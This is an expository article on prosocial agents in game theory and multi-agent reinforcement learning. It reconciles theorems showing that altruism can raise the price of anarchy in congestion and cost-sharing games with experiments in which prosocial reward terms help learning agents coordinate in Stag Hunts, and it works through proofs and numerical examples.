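# Prosocial AI agents: worst-case equilibrium bounds and learned outcomes as evidence

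## The two findings and what each one measures

A prosocial agent is a decision-maker whose goal includes what other agents receive. A designer can build one in software by adding a prosocial reward term, a part of the agent's reward that depends on the other agents' rewards. Game theorists and machine-learning researchers have both studied whether groups of prosocial agents do better than groups of purely self-interested ones, and their answers at first appear to be opposite.

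The game theorists' finding is a set of theorems about worst cases. In some kinds of games, altruism raises the price of anarchy, meaning that the worst outcome altruistic players can settle into is further from the ideal than the worst outcome selfish players can settle into. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) proved bounds of this kind in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* and called the trend counter-intuitive.

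The machine-learning answer comes from experiments. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) found that learning agents with a stake in their partner's reward often settle on good joint behaviour where selfish agents don't. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) found a gain from shared rewards in two of the three simulated environments.

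Both results can be true because they measure different things. To see this, readers need some vocabulary and a common measure of altruism, since nearly every paper uses its own scale.

### Games and their equilibria

In this literature, a game is any situation in which several players each make a choice and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. A strategy is a player's full plan for choosing. Results are measured either as costs, which players want to be low, or as rewards, which they want to be high. The social cost is the sum of all players' own costs, not counting any weight they put on each other's costs. Social welfare is the same sum for rewards.

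A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no single player gains by changing its own. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. In the Stag Hunt, two players each decide whether to hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. In the version Peysakhovich and Lerer used for their simplest experiment, a forager always gets 1, two hunters get 2 each, and a lone hunter gets some amount *g* below 1. Hunting together is an equilibrium because a player who switches to foraging drops from 2 to 1. Foraging together is also an equilibrium because a player who switches to hunting drops from 1 to *g*. Total welfare is 4 when both hunt and 2 when both forage.

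The price of anarchy is the worst equilibrium's social cost divided by the lowest possible social cost. For rewards, the ratio is inverted, so 1 is still the best value and larger values are worse. The Stag Hunt above has a price of anarchy of 4/2 = 2. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium, here 4/4 = 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the gap between the two as what a designer could recover by steering agents to a better equilibrium without changing the rewards.

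Many of the theorems concern congestion games, in which players choose resources that become worse for each user as more players use them. Garrido-Merchán works through the smallest example, in which traffic chooses between two roads. One road always takes time 1. The other takes a time equal to the share of the traffic on it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, because it is never slower than the first, and everybody travels for time 1. A planner would send half the traffic along each road, for an average time of 0.75. The ratio of the selfish average to the planner's is 4/3, and because this game has only one equilibrium, 4/3 is both the price of anarchy and the price of stability.

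### Agents that learn

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (its rule for acting, the counterpart of a strategy) to collect more of them. A training run is one pass from the starting policy to the final one. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random elements, such as the starting policy and the actions the agent happens to try. If two runs of Stag Hunt differ only in their seed, one pair of agents may end up hunting and the other foraging.

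The learned outcome is the behaviour that agents show at the end of training, usually averaged over runs with different random seeds. Willis and colleagues used five seeds per setting, and Peysakhovich and Lerer ran 100 replicates in one of their five-player games.

### One scale for altruism

Let $C_i(s)$ be the cost to player *i* when the players use the strategies *s*. An agent with altruism weight α tries to minimise

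$$C_i(s) + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} C_j(s),$$

its own cost plus α times the others' cost. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 it counts everyone equally, itself included. For rewards the sum is the same, with maximising in place of minimising.

Chen and colleagues write the objective as (1−α) times own cost plus α times the social cost *C*. It looks different, but the social cost already contains the player's own cost, so

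$$(1-\alpha)C_i + \alpha C = (1-\alpha)C_i + \alpha C_i + \alpha\sum_{j\neq i} C_j = C_i + \alpha\sum_{j\neq i} C_j .$$

The two forms are identical whenever the social cost is the plain sum of the players' costs, as it is in congestion games. (They can part in the "valid utility games" of the same paper, where total welfare may exceed the sum of what the players receive.)

Peysakhovich and Lerer give an agent (1−*a*) times its own reward plus *a* times its partner's. Dividing by 1−*a* gives own reward plus *a*/(1−*a*) times the partner's. Division by a positive number changes no agent's ranking of outcomes and so leaves the equilibria where they were. The conversion is

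$$\alpha = \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

A weight of *a* = 1/3 corresponds to α = 0.5, and the setting that the experimenters call "fully prosocial", *a* = 0.5, corresponds to α = 1. For α between 0 and 1, the price-of-anarchy bound for congestion games with linear costs is highest at α = 1, where it is 3, compared with 5/2 for selfish players. The experimenters used this same weight in the two-player case, so one cannot reconcile the two findings by supposing that the theorems concern extreme altruism and the experiments mild altruism.

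Weights above α = 1 describe agents that value others more than themselves. Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, reports an earlier result by Caragiannis and colleagues whose scale extends into this range, where the bound grows without limit. Peysakhovich and Lerer did not test this range. They tested only *a* = 0 and *a* = 0.5, and warned that an agent with *a* close to 1 may learn a policy that is bad for itself and socially inefficient.

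With more than two players, the conversion needs care because experimenters often mix in an average where theorists use a sum. Peysakhovich and Lerer did this in their five-player "weak-link" game, where everyone's success depends on the lowest effort in the group. They combined an agent's own reward with the average of all five players' rewards. If the two parts get equal weight, the agent's own reward has a weight of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and each other player's has a weight of 0.1, so α is only 1/6. Agents called "prosocial" in the same paper can therefore differ sixfold in α. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) also describes mixing an agent's own reward with mean group welfare to induce cooperation.

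Willis and colleagues let each agent keep a share *s* of its reward and split the rest evenly among the other *n*−1. With seven players, *s* = 0.29 corresponds to an α of about 0.4, which is less selfless than it may sound, because the remaining 71% is split among six others, about 12% each. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses α for the weight on oneself, so its scale runs from 0 (selfless) to 1 (selfish). The table labels that weight *w* and omits the paper's extra term for fairness.

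| Source | Objective as written | α on the common scale | Setting that gives α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | (1−α) own + α social cost | α | α = 1 |
| Caragiannis and colleagues, as reported by Bilò | (1−γ) own + γ others' total | γ/(1−γ) | γ = 1/2 |
| Peysakhovich and Lerer, two players | (1−*a*) own + *a* partner's | *a*/(1−*a*) | *a* = 1/2 |
| Own reward mixed with the mean of all *n* | (1−*a*) own + *a* mean | *a*/(*n* − (*n*−1)*a*) | *a* = 1 |
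| Willis and colleagues | *s* own + (1−*s*) split among the others | (1−*s*)/((*n*−1)*s*) | *s* = 1/*n* |
| Wei and colleagues, two players | *w* own + (1−*w*) other's | (1−*w*)/*w* | *w* = 1/2 |

### The two measurements side by side

For a class of games 𝒢 whose players all have altruism weight α, the theorists' number is

$$\mathrm{PoA}(\mathcal{G},\alpha) = \sup_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \; \sup_{s \in NE(G^{\alpha})} \frac{C(s)}{C(s^{*})}.$$

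Here $G^{\alpha}$ is the game *G* with altruistic players, $NE(G^{\alpha})$ is its set of Nash equilibria, and $s^{*}$ is the arrangement with the lowest social cost. The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. The weight α affects only the set of equilibria. Chen and colleagues keep the original social cost in both the numerator and the denominator because they want to measure how the system performs, and a player's concern for others does not by itself reduce anyone's travel time.

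The experimenters' number, for *m* environments and *K* seeds, is

$$L(\alpha) = \frac{1}{mK}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{K} W_e\!\left(\pi^{\alpha}_{e,k}\right),$$

where $\pi^{\alpha}_{e,k}$ stands for the policies that agents with weight α have learned in environment *e* by the end of run *k*, and $W_e$ is the welfare that those policies achieve. Papers generally keep the environments apart and report a mean over seeds for each (the case *m* = 1). The usual evidence for prosocial rewards is that *L*(α) exceeds *L*(0).

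A single bad equilibrium is enough to determine the price of anarchy, even if players rarely reach it. The Stag Hunt with payoffs 1 and 2 has a price of anarchy of 2 whether pairs of learners forage in 99 of 100 runs or in 1 of 100, but mean welfare is 2.02 in the first case and 3.98 in the second. This difference matters in practice if worst equilibria are hard to reach, and two recent papers suggest that they are. According to *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026), equilibria that attain worst-case bounds are likely to be rare. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that gradient-like learning moves away from the worst equilibrium in the standard three-player example behind the 5/2 bound. That example has selfish players, so the proof does not cover altruistic learners.

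Averages, by contrast, can hide failures in individual runs. In the environment Commons Harvest, where agents share apple patches that die if picked bare, Willis and colleagues measured a mean collective reward of 208 at α of about 0.2, but the standard deviation across the seeds was 231, so the mean is a poor guide to any single run. If a failure occurs in one run in twenty, five seeds will miss it more than three times out of four. Even a perfect price of anarchy would not rule such failures out, because the ratio covers only players who have reached an equilibrium. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, points out that players may fail to coordinate even when every equilibrium is optimal, unless there is a single pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises).

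The two findings also cover different ranges of games. The class of linear congestion games contains every game in which each resource's cost is a straight-line function of its number of users, with any number of players and any layout of resources. A bound for the class is an upper limit for every game in it, and a particular game may fall far below that limit. A higher bound therefore doesn't mean that altruism harms every game in the class, and some linear congestion games do improve. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that in one subclass, where each player chooses a single resource from the same set, the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to exactly 1 as α goes from 0 to 1. Bilò reports this result, but his reading of their work as proof that altruism never helps in linear congestion games and can only make them less efficient is too strong.

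An experiment's results cover only the environments it tests, so the average depends on the choice of environments. Peysakhovich and Lerer chose environments for their Stag Hunt structure. Willis and colleagues took three from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments, and sharing rewards brought no gain in one of them, Externality Mushrooms.

The two findings also differ in what they compare. The price of anarchy compares altruists with the optimum, so measuring the effect of altruism requires comparing PoA(𝒢, α) with PoA(𝒢, 0), and the two numbers may come from different games. They do in the example that Chen and colleagues use for cost-sharing games, where players split the price of the facilities they use. The price of one facility in that example depends on α, so each altruism weight has its own worst game. The experiments compare altruistic agents with selfish ones in the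 same environment, which is closer to the choice a designer faces.

Studies of learned outcomes seldom compare their results with the optimum because the calculation is often impractical. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) point out in *D3C* that an exact price of anarchy requires both the best achievable welfare and the worst equilibrium, and that computing it is intractable for games in general. Willis and colleagues instead used the welfare reached by agents trained on the team's total reward, but in Commons Harvest this was below the optimum. A single agent alone on the map collected more than all seven together, so the group would have collected more if six of its members had stayed idle and out of the way.

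Because the price of anarchy is a ratio, adding a fixed amount to every player's cost changes it without changing anyone's incentives. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) aims to correct this distortion. In the traffic example, adding a delay of 1 to both roads raises the equilibrium cost to 2 and the optimal cost to 1.75. The difference between the two costs stays at 0.25, but the ratio drops from 4/3 to 8/7, even though drivers choose the same roads as before.

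## How altruism raises the worst-case bound

An altruistic player who would gain by leaving a bad arrangement may stay because leaving would hurt the others. Altruism can therefore sustain bad arrangements that selfish players would abandon, and one of these may be the worst equilibrium.

A cost-sharing game is a simple example of this. Ten players each need one of two facilities, and the users of a facility split its price equally. One facility costs 1 and the other costs 20. Suppose all ten use the expensive one and pay 2 each. A player who switches to the cheap one pays its full price of 1 and saves 1. The other nine then pay 20 between them instead of 18, so the switch costs them 2 in total.

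A selfish player switches anyway. The others then have even more reason to follow, and the social cost falls to 1. A player with α = 0.5 counts the others' loss of 2 as a loss of 1, which cancels the player's own saving, and so has no reason to move. All ten can stay where they are at a social cost of 20. Chen and colleagues use this game, with the expensive facility priced at *n*/(1−α) for *n* players, to show that their bound for cost sharing is exact.

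In any game, a player with altruism weight α stays put when, for every switch open to it,

$$\text{own saving} \;\le\; \alpha \times \text{harm to the others}.$$

At α = 1, this means a player stays unless switching would lower the social cost. The equilibria of fully altruistic players are therefore the arrangements that no player can improve alone. The optimum is always one of them, but there may be others that can be improved only if several players move together. In the facilities game, the first departure raises the social cost from 20 to 21, and the cost stays at 21 until the tenth player has moved.

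A departure can also help the other players. Altruism then gives the player an extra reason to leave, which makes the bad arrangement harder to sustain. Whether altruism raises or lowers the worst-case bound depends on whether departures in the worst games of a class harm or help the others.

### The smoothness proof

Chen and colleagues bounded the cost of every equilibrium by adapting the smoothness argument, a type of proof that Tim Roughgarden had set out for selfish players. The argument adds up the cost each player would face if that player alone switched to its part of the optimum.

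Take an equilibrium *s* and an optimal arrangement *s*\*. Write $C_{-i}$ for the total cost of everyone except player *i*, and $(s_i^*, s_{-i})$ for the arrangement in which player *i* has switched to its part of the optimum and everybody else has stayed. Because *s* is an equilibrium, the switch doesn't pay:

$$C_i(s) + \alpha C_{-i}(s) \;\le\; C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) + \alpha C_{-i}(s_i^*, s_{-i}).$$

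Moving the others' current cost to the right-hand side gives

$$C_i(s) \;\le\; C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) + \alpha\left[C_{-i}(s_i^*, s_{-i}) - C_{-i}(s)\right].$$

The bracketed term is the harm the switch would do to the others. When it is positive, a larger α increases the right-hand side, so the inequality allows a higher-cost equilibrium. When it is negative, a larger α makes the inequality stricter.

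There is one such inequality for each player. Adding them up turns the left-hand side into the social cost:

$$C(s) \;\le\; \sum_i \Big( C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) + \alpha\left[C_{-i}(s_i^*, s_{-i}) - C_{-i}(s)\right] \Big).$$

The sum on the right is awkward because it mixes *n* different arrangements, each with one player out of place. A game is smooth, in the sense needed here, if two fixed numbers λ and μ limit that sum for every pair of arrangements:

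$$\sum_i \Big( C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) + \alpha\left[C_{-i}(s_i^*, s_{-i}) - C_{-i}(s)\right] \Big) \;\le\; \lambda C(s^*) + \mu C(s).$$

Combining the last two lines gives $C(s) \le \lambda C(s^*) + \mu C(s)$. If μ is below 1, this rearranges to

$$\frac{C(s)}{C(s^*)} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}.$$

The hard part is finding λ and μ for a given class of games. For linear congestion games, Chen and colleagues first show that they need only consider resources whose delay equals their number of users, because several such resources that players must use together can reproduce any other linear delay.

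Suppose such a resource has *x* users in the equilibrium and *y* in the optimum. A player who joins it pays *x*+1 and adds 1 to the cost of each of the *x* players already there, which makes *x*+1+α*x* in an altruist's accounting. A player who leaves it relieves each of the *x*−1 remaining users by 1, which takes off α(*x*−1). Over all players, the resource contributes at most

$$\big((1+\alpha)x+1\big)\,y \;-\; \alpha x(x-1).$$

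It may contribute less, because a player who uses the resource in both arrangements neither joins nor leaves it. The key lemma is that, for whole numbers *x* and *y* and any α from 0 to 1,

$$\big((1+\alpha)x+1\big)\,y - \alpha x(x-1) \;\le\; \frac{5+4\alpha}{3}\,y^2 + \frac{1-\alpha}{3}\,x^2.$$

Since *x* users who each pay *x* pay $x^2$ together, the $x^2$ terms add up to $C(s)$ and the $y^2$ terms to $C(s^*)$. So λ = (5+4α)/3 and μ = (1−α)/3, and the bound is

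$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu} = \frac{5+4\alpha}{2+\alpha}.$$

As altruism α rises from 0 to 1, λ rises from 5/3 to 3, because altruists count the harm they would do by joining the resources they use in the optimum. μ falls from 1/3 to 0, because they also count the relief they would give others by leaving their current resources. The rise in λ has the larger effect, so the bound increases from 2.5 to 3.

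Caragiannis and colleagues had already proved this bound for pure equilibria, and Chen and colleagues observed that the earlier proof was implicitly a smoothness argument. The argument uses only the fact that no player gains on average by switching to its part of the optimum, so the bound also holds for players who randomise and for the long-run average play of no-regret learners. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) instead computes the exact price of anarchy by solving a linear program, and plots it for 20 users over a range that includes every α from 0 to 1.

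### What the bounds are for four classes of games

The table gives the bounds at three altruism weights, and includes the price of stability where Chen and colleagues bound it. $H_n$ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is about 2.93 for ten players.

| Class of games | Measure | Formula | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion games | Price of anarchy | (5+4α)/(2+α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
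| Linear congestion games | Price of stability, at most | 2/(1+α) | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Cost sharing, 10 players | Price of anarchy | *n*/(1−α) | 10 | 20 | unbounded |
| Cost sharing, 10 players | Price of stability, at most | (1−α)$H_n$ + α | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1 |
| Valid utility games | Price of anarchy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Symmetric linear congestion games, one resource each | Price of anarchy, pure equilibria only | 4/(3+α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

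The bound rises most steeply for cost sharing. The smoothness parameters are λ = *n* and μ = α, so μ reaches 1 at α = 1 and smoothness no longer gives a bound. The example with two facilities shows that no other finite bound exists there. If everyone uses the expensive facility and one player switches to the other, the group must pay for both, which raises the social cost by 1. Fully altruistic players will therefore stay, however much the expensive facility costs.

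Altruism doesn't change the worst-case bound in valid utility games. In these games, players choose items from a common pool, and total welfare depends only on which items somebody has chosen. An item adds less welfare the more items the group already has, and each player's reward is at least what its choice adds to the total. The proof uses that added welfare as a floor both for what a selfish player would get by switching and for the corresponding altruistic quantity, so any mixture of the two has the same floor.

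Chen and colleagues give a two-player case in which the bound of 2 is exact. The first player takes item 1 or item 2 and gets a reward of 1 either way. The second takes item 1 or nothing. If the first player holds item 1 and the second holds nothing, welfare is 1. Welfare would be 2 if the first moved to item 2 and the second took item 1, but neither move raises welfare on its own, so concern for the other player gives neither of them a reason to move.

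The last row of the table covers the subclass of congestion games in which Caragiannis and colleagues proved that altruism lowers the bound. A small example shows why. Two drivers choose between a road whose delay equals its number of users and a road that always takes 2. Their total delay is 4 if they share the first road and 1 + 2 = 3 if they split up. A driver who leaves the shared road gains nothing but saves the other driver 1. Selfish drivers may therefore both stay, which gives a ratio of 4/3 to the best outcome, while a driver with any α above 0 leaves. If the constant delay is 2+α instead, a driver with weight α is just willing to stay, and the ratio is 4/(3+α), which matches the bound in the table.

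In this class, the bound of 4/(3+α) holds only for pure equilibria. Suppose *m* players each choose among *m* identical resources at random. The expected social cost is 2*m*−1 and the optimum is *m*, so with ten players the ratio is 1.9. Chen and colleagues prove that choosing at random remains an equilibrium at every altruism weight and that the ratio approaches 2 as *m* grows. A smoothness proof would also apply to these randomising players, so it cannot give a bound as low as 4/(3+α).

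### Why the best equilibrium improves

The price-of-stability bounds in the table all fall to 1, even in the two classes where the price of anarchy rises. The proof of these bounds assigns each arrangement a number called a potential. When one player switches, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's own objective. The arrangement with the lowest potential is an equilibrium, because a player who could gain by switching would lower the potential further.

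In a congestion game with selfish players and delays equal to the number of users, a resource with *x* users adds 1 + 2 + … + *x* = *x*(*x*+1)/2 to the potential Φ. The same resource adds $x^2$ to the social cost. For players with altruism weight α, the potential is a weighted mixture of the two:

$$\Phi^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,\Phi + \alpha\, C.$$

Since *x*(*x*+1)/2 lies between $x^2/2$ and $x^2$, the mixture lies between (1+α)/2 times the social cost and the social cost itself. If *s* has the lowest potential, then

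$$\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,C(s) \;\le\; \Phi^{\alpha}(s) \;\le\; \Phi^{\alpha}(s^*) \;\le\; C(s^*),$$

which gives $C(s) \le \frac{2}{1+\alpha}\,C(s^*)$. At α = 1 the potential and the social cost are the same function, so the arrangement with the lowest potential is the optimum. For weights below that, 2/(1+α) is only an upper limit, and *Price of anarchy in congestion games with altruistic/spiteful players* (2020) adds a later upper bound for sufficiently altruistic players.

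Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, proves that in any single congestion game, the social cost of the lowest-potential equilibrium never increases as altruism α rises. However, players may end up at a different equilibrium.

*Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) offers an intuition for both trends, suggesting that altruists accept more arrangements as stable, so the worst stable arrangement gets worse and the best gets better. This helps explain the games behind the rising bounds, but it isn't a general rule, since altruism removes an equilibrium and adds none in the two-driver example. The potential gives a firmer explanation of the better best case, because it moves towards the social cost as α grows, whether or not the number of equilibria increases.

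Research on road tolls has also found a perfect best case alongside a worse worst case. A marginal-cost toll charges each user for the delay that user causes the others. A selfish driver who pays it has the same incentives as an untolled driver with α = 1. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, find that this toll brings the price of stability to 1 but raises the price of anarchy for linear delays from 2.5 to 3. The price of anarchy also rises from 9.58 to 13 for delays that may grow with the square of the number of users, and from 41.54 to 57.36 for cubic delays.

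Intervening doesn't have to raise the price of anarchy. Paccagnan and colleagues also design tolls that minimise the worst case directly, using only each resource's own delay function, and for linear delays these lower the price of anarchy to 2.012. The marginal-cost toll and full altruism do worse because both reward a player for the effect of a single switch on the total delay. When a bad arrangement needs several switches to repair, the first may raise that total.

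### One fixed game that gets worse

The rise in the bound for linear congestion games implies that at least one game gets worse, since a game with a ratio near 3 at α = 1 cannot have had a ratio above 2.5 at α = 0. The rise doesn't identify that game because, as Milchtaich also points out, a class bound may come from a different game at each altruism weight. To find out which game gets worse, and how much worse it gets, one has to hold a game fixed and change only α.

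Chen and colleagues use a game with three players and six resources to prove that the congestion bound is exact. Some of the delays in their game depend on α. This report fixes those delays at their values for α = 0.5. Resources H1, H2 and H3 then each have a delay of 1.5 times their number of users, and G1, G2 and G3 each have a delay equal to their number of users. Each player has a short route and a long one.

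| Player | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | H1, G1 | H2, H3, G2 |
| Ben | H2, G2 | H1, H3, G3 |
| Cat | H3, G3 | H1, H2, G1 |

The short routes don't overlap, so if everyone takes one, each player's cost is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. A player on a long route uses the H resources of both other players and one of their G resources. The costs are as follows.

| Who takes the long route | Ann | Ben | Cat | Social cost |
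|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Ann | 8 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| Ann and Ben | 7 | 8 | 6.5 | 21.5 |
| Everybody | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |

The game looks the same from each player's position, so the remaining cases repeat these totals with the names exchanged.

Selfish players always prefer the short route. If both others take short routes, Cat's cost is 2.5 on the short route and 8 on the long one. These costs become 4 and 7 if only Ann takes a long route, 5 and 8 if only Ben does, and 6.5 and 7 if both do. The short route is therefore a dominant strategy, and the only equilibrium is the optimum at 7.5.

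Now suppose everybody is on a long route and Cat considers returning to the short one. Cat's own delay would fall by 0.5. On the H resources, the effects on Ann and Ben cancel out, because each of them would face 1.5 more delay on H3 and 1.5 less on the resource that Cat had left. But Ben would have to share G3, which he had to himself, and that would add 1 to his delay. The others' total delay would therefore rise by 1, so Cat returns if α is below 0.5, stays if it is above 0.5, and is indifferent at exactly 0.5.

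At α = 1 the all-long arrangement is therefore a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player would do worse by its own altruistic objective if it switched. Any single return raises the social cost from 21 to 21.5. The optimum is also a strict equilibrium, since a lone move to a long route raises the social cost from 7.5 to 17. There are no other pure equilibria, because with one player on a long route, that player can lower the social cost by returning, and with two, any of the three players can lower it by switching.

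The worst pure equilibrium thus has a cost of 7.5 when players are selfish and 21, or 2.8 times the optimum, when they are fully altruistic. The price of stability doesn't change, because the optimum is an equilibrium at every level of altruism. Altruism only adds a second, worse equilibrium.

Altruism raises this game's ratio much more than it raises the bound for the class. Between α = 0 and α = 0.5, the game's ratio rises from 1 to 2.8, while the bound for linear congestion games rises by 12%, from 2.5 to 2.8. The increase in the bound is small only because other games in the class already had a ratio of 2.5 with selfish players.

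One of those other games has the same routes. Milchtaich's lecture slides, which share his article's title, treat the example as a family of games in which the delay on each H resource is (1+*a*) times its number of users, with *a* fixed between 0 and 1. The all-long arrangement is an equilibrium whenever α is at least *a*, and its cost is then (5+4*a*)/(2+*a*) times the optimum. With *a* = 0, even selfish players can remain on the long routes, at 2.5 times the optimal cost. With *a* = 1, the ratio rises to 3, but only players with α = 1 stay on those routes.

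In each game in this family, the ratio changes in a single step, when α reaches *a*. The smooth curve (5+4α)/(2+α) appears only if we choose a different game for each α, the one whose players have just become willing to stay. In the game with delays of 1.5*x* and *x*, the short route is still dominant at a weight of 0.4, and raising the weight from 0.6 to 1 does not make the worst pure equilibrium any worse.

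### When altruism cannot create such a trap

Altruism can raise the cost of the worst equilibrium even when all players have the same options, though the increase may be small. Milchtaich constructs a game in which two players choose from the same four options. When the altruism weight α is below 0.75, every equilibrium is optimal, with a cost of 15. From 0.75 upwards, there are also equilibria with a cost of 16, about 7% more. In these, one player uses a high-cost resource alone. Switching to lower-cost resources would save that player 1.5 but add 2 to the other player's cost through crowding. The player therefore stays when 1.5 is no more than 2α, which is true once α reaches 0.75.

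Milchtaich also identifies conditions under which altruism cannot make the worst pure equilibrium worse. One, called flow monotonicity, is that for any two arrangements that put different numbers of users on the resources, a single player can switch from the first arrangement so that every resource's number of users stays between its values in the two. Players can then move one at a time from one arrangement to the other without overcrowding any resource on the way. The other conditions are that delays are non-negative and that each extra user of a resource adds at least as much to the social cost as the one before. When all three hold, the price of anarchy never rises as α increases from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 at α = 1.

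The six-resource game does not meet the condition. Each H resource has two users when everybody takes the long route and one when everybody takes the short route, but the first player to switch from the long route to the short one puts a third user on one of them. The condition does hold when every player picks one resource from the same set, because one can always move a player from a resource with too many users to one with too few. The bound of Caragiannis and colleagues falls to 1 in this same class of games.

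The trap also depends on players having to move all at once. Suppose everybody is on a long route in the six-resource game, and Cat can send part of her traffic along the short one. If she moves a fraction ε, the social cost becomes

$$21 - 6\varepsilon + 6.5\,\varepsilon^2.$$

Moving half of the traffic lowers the social cost to about 19.6, while moving all of it raises the cost to 21.5. A fully altruistic player would therefore move some of its traffic if it could divide it, but would stay if it had to move all of it. Milchtaich proves that in games with divisible traffic and linear delays, more altruism never raises the social cost at equilibrium.

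Very large populations of very small players behave in the same way. For linear delays and a continuous flow of traffic, Chen and colleagues derive a bound of 4/(3+2α−α²), which falls from 1.33 to 1.07 to 1 at the three weights in the table. The two-road example with selfish travel time 1 and optimal travel time 0.75 is one such case. Drivers with α = 0.5 treat the congestible road as if its delay were 1.5 times the share of traffic on it, so they use it only until that share reaches two thirds. Their average travel time is 7/9, or about 0.78, which eliminates almost nine tenths of the excess travel time from selfish driving.

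## How prosocial rewards change what agents learn

In the games behind the rising bounds, concern for others can keep a player in a bad arrangement because leaving would hurt the others. The Stag Hunt has the opposite structure. If both players are foraging and one switches to hunting, the other gets at least as much as before, so concern for a partner never gives an agent a reason to keep foraging. It does give an agent an extra reason to keep hunting when both hunt, because stopping would leave the partner to face the stag alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer based a theorem about learning on this asymmetry.

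### When an agent chooses to hunt

Suppose two agents each get a reward of 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging regardless of what the other does, and −4 for hunting alone (an illustrative value). If a selfish agent believes its partner will hunt with probability *p*, its expected reward is 2*p* − 4(1−*p*) from hunting and 1 from foraging. It hunts only if *p* is at least 5/6, or about 83%.

For an agent with altruism weight α, the payoffs become:

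| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts | 2 + 2α | −4 + α |
| Agent forages | 1 − 4α | 1 + α |

If the partner hunts, hunting is better for the agent by 1 + 6α. If the partner forages, hunting is worse by 5, whatever α is, because a forager gets 1 in either case. The agent therefore hunts when

$$p(1+6\alpha) \;\ge\; 5(1-p), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p \;\ge\; \frac{5}{6+6\alpha}.$$

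The threshold is 0.83 for a selfish agent, 0.56 at α = 0.5 and 0.42 at α = 1. It drops because a prosocial agent also counts the 6 points its partner would lose by hunting alone.

The threshold marks the edge of a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning ends at a given outcome. In the model of Peysakhovich and Lerer, each agent picks the better action given its belief, watches what its partner does, and moves its belief in that direction. If both agents start above their thresholds, they both hunt, which strengthens their beliefs, so they keep hunting; if both start below, they keep foraging. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on whose belief crosses its threshold first.

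To see the size of the effect, suppose that each agent's starting belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Pair | Certain to end up hunting | Certain to end up foraging | Depends on the learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 2.8% | 69.4% | 27.8% |
| One with α = 1, one selfish | 9.7% | 34.7% | 55.6% |
| Both with α = 1 | 34.0% | 17.4% | 48.6% |

Making one agent prosocial halves the chance that the pair is bound to forage. But most of the probability removed moves into the undecided column, so the benefit of one prosocial agent depends heavily on how the two agents learn.

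### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem covers every two-player game in which joint hunting pays *h*, foraging beside a hunter pays *c*, joint foraging pays *m*, hunting alone pays *g*, and *h* > *c* ≥ *m* > *g*. On the common scale for α, the threshold is

$$p^{*} = \frac{(m-g)-\alpha(c-m)}{(1+\alpha)(h+m-g-c)}.$$

The belief in a partner's cooperation that a player needs before hunting falls as α rises, so learning leads to joint hunting from more starting beliefs when either player is more prosocial. The theorem also states that if either player is prosocial enough, learning that starts from beliefs strictly between 0 and 1 can reach only joint hunting.

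Setting the threshold to zero gives the weight at which an agent would hunt whatever its partner does, α = (*m*−*g*)/(*c*−*m*). At that weight, an agent that hunts beside a forager values the forager's gain as much as its own loss. But in the game above, and in the matrix game that Peysakhovich and Lerer used for their experiments, *c* equals *m*. The forager gains nothing from a lone hunter, so no finite α brings the threshold to zero. Only an agent that ignores its own reward entirely would hunt regardless. At α = 1, the theorem therefore guarantees only a larger basin, and joint foraging remains an equilibrium.

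The proof relies on having two players who meet repeatedly, don't condition their choices on past play, and have beliefs that move in the right direction. Prosociality must also leave the good equilibrium in place and create no new bad ones, which the payoff ordering ensures. A corollary extends the result to symmetric games with more than two strategies, provided that every pair of strategies forms a Stag Hunt and both players choose the same strategy in every pure equilibrium.

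### Stag Hunts with trained agents

Most of these experiments use policy-gradient learners, which hold no explicit beliefs. They become more likely to choose whichever action currently earns more reward, and hunting earns more when the partner's actual probability of hunting is above the same threshold. With payoffs of 2 and 1, the threshold at α = 1 is below one half for every value of *g*. Two agents with α = 1 that start out equally likely to hunt or forage will therefore drift towards hunting, while selfish ones drift towards foraging whenever *g* is negative.

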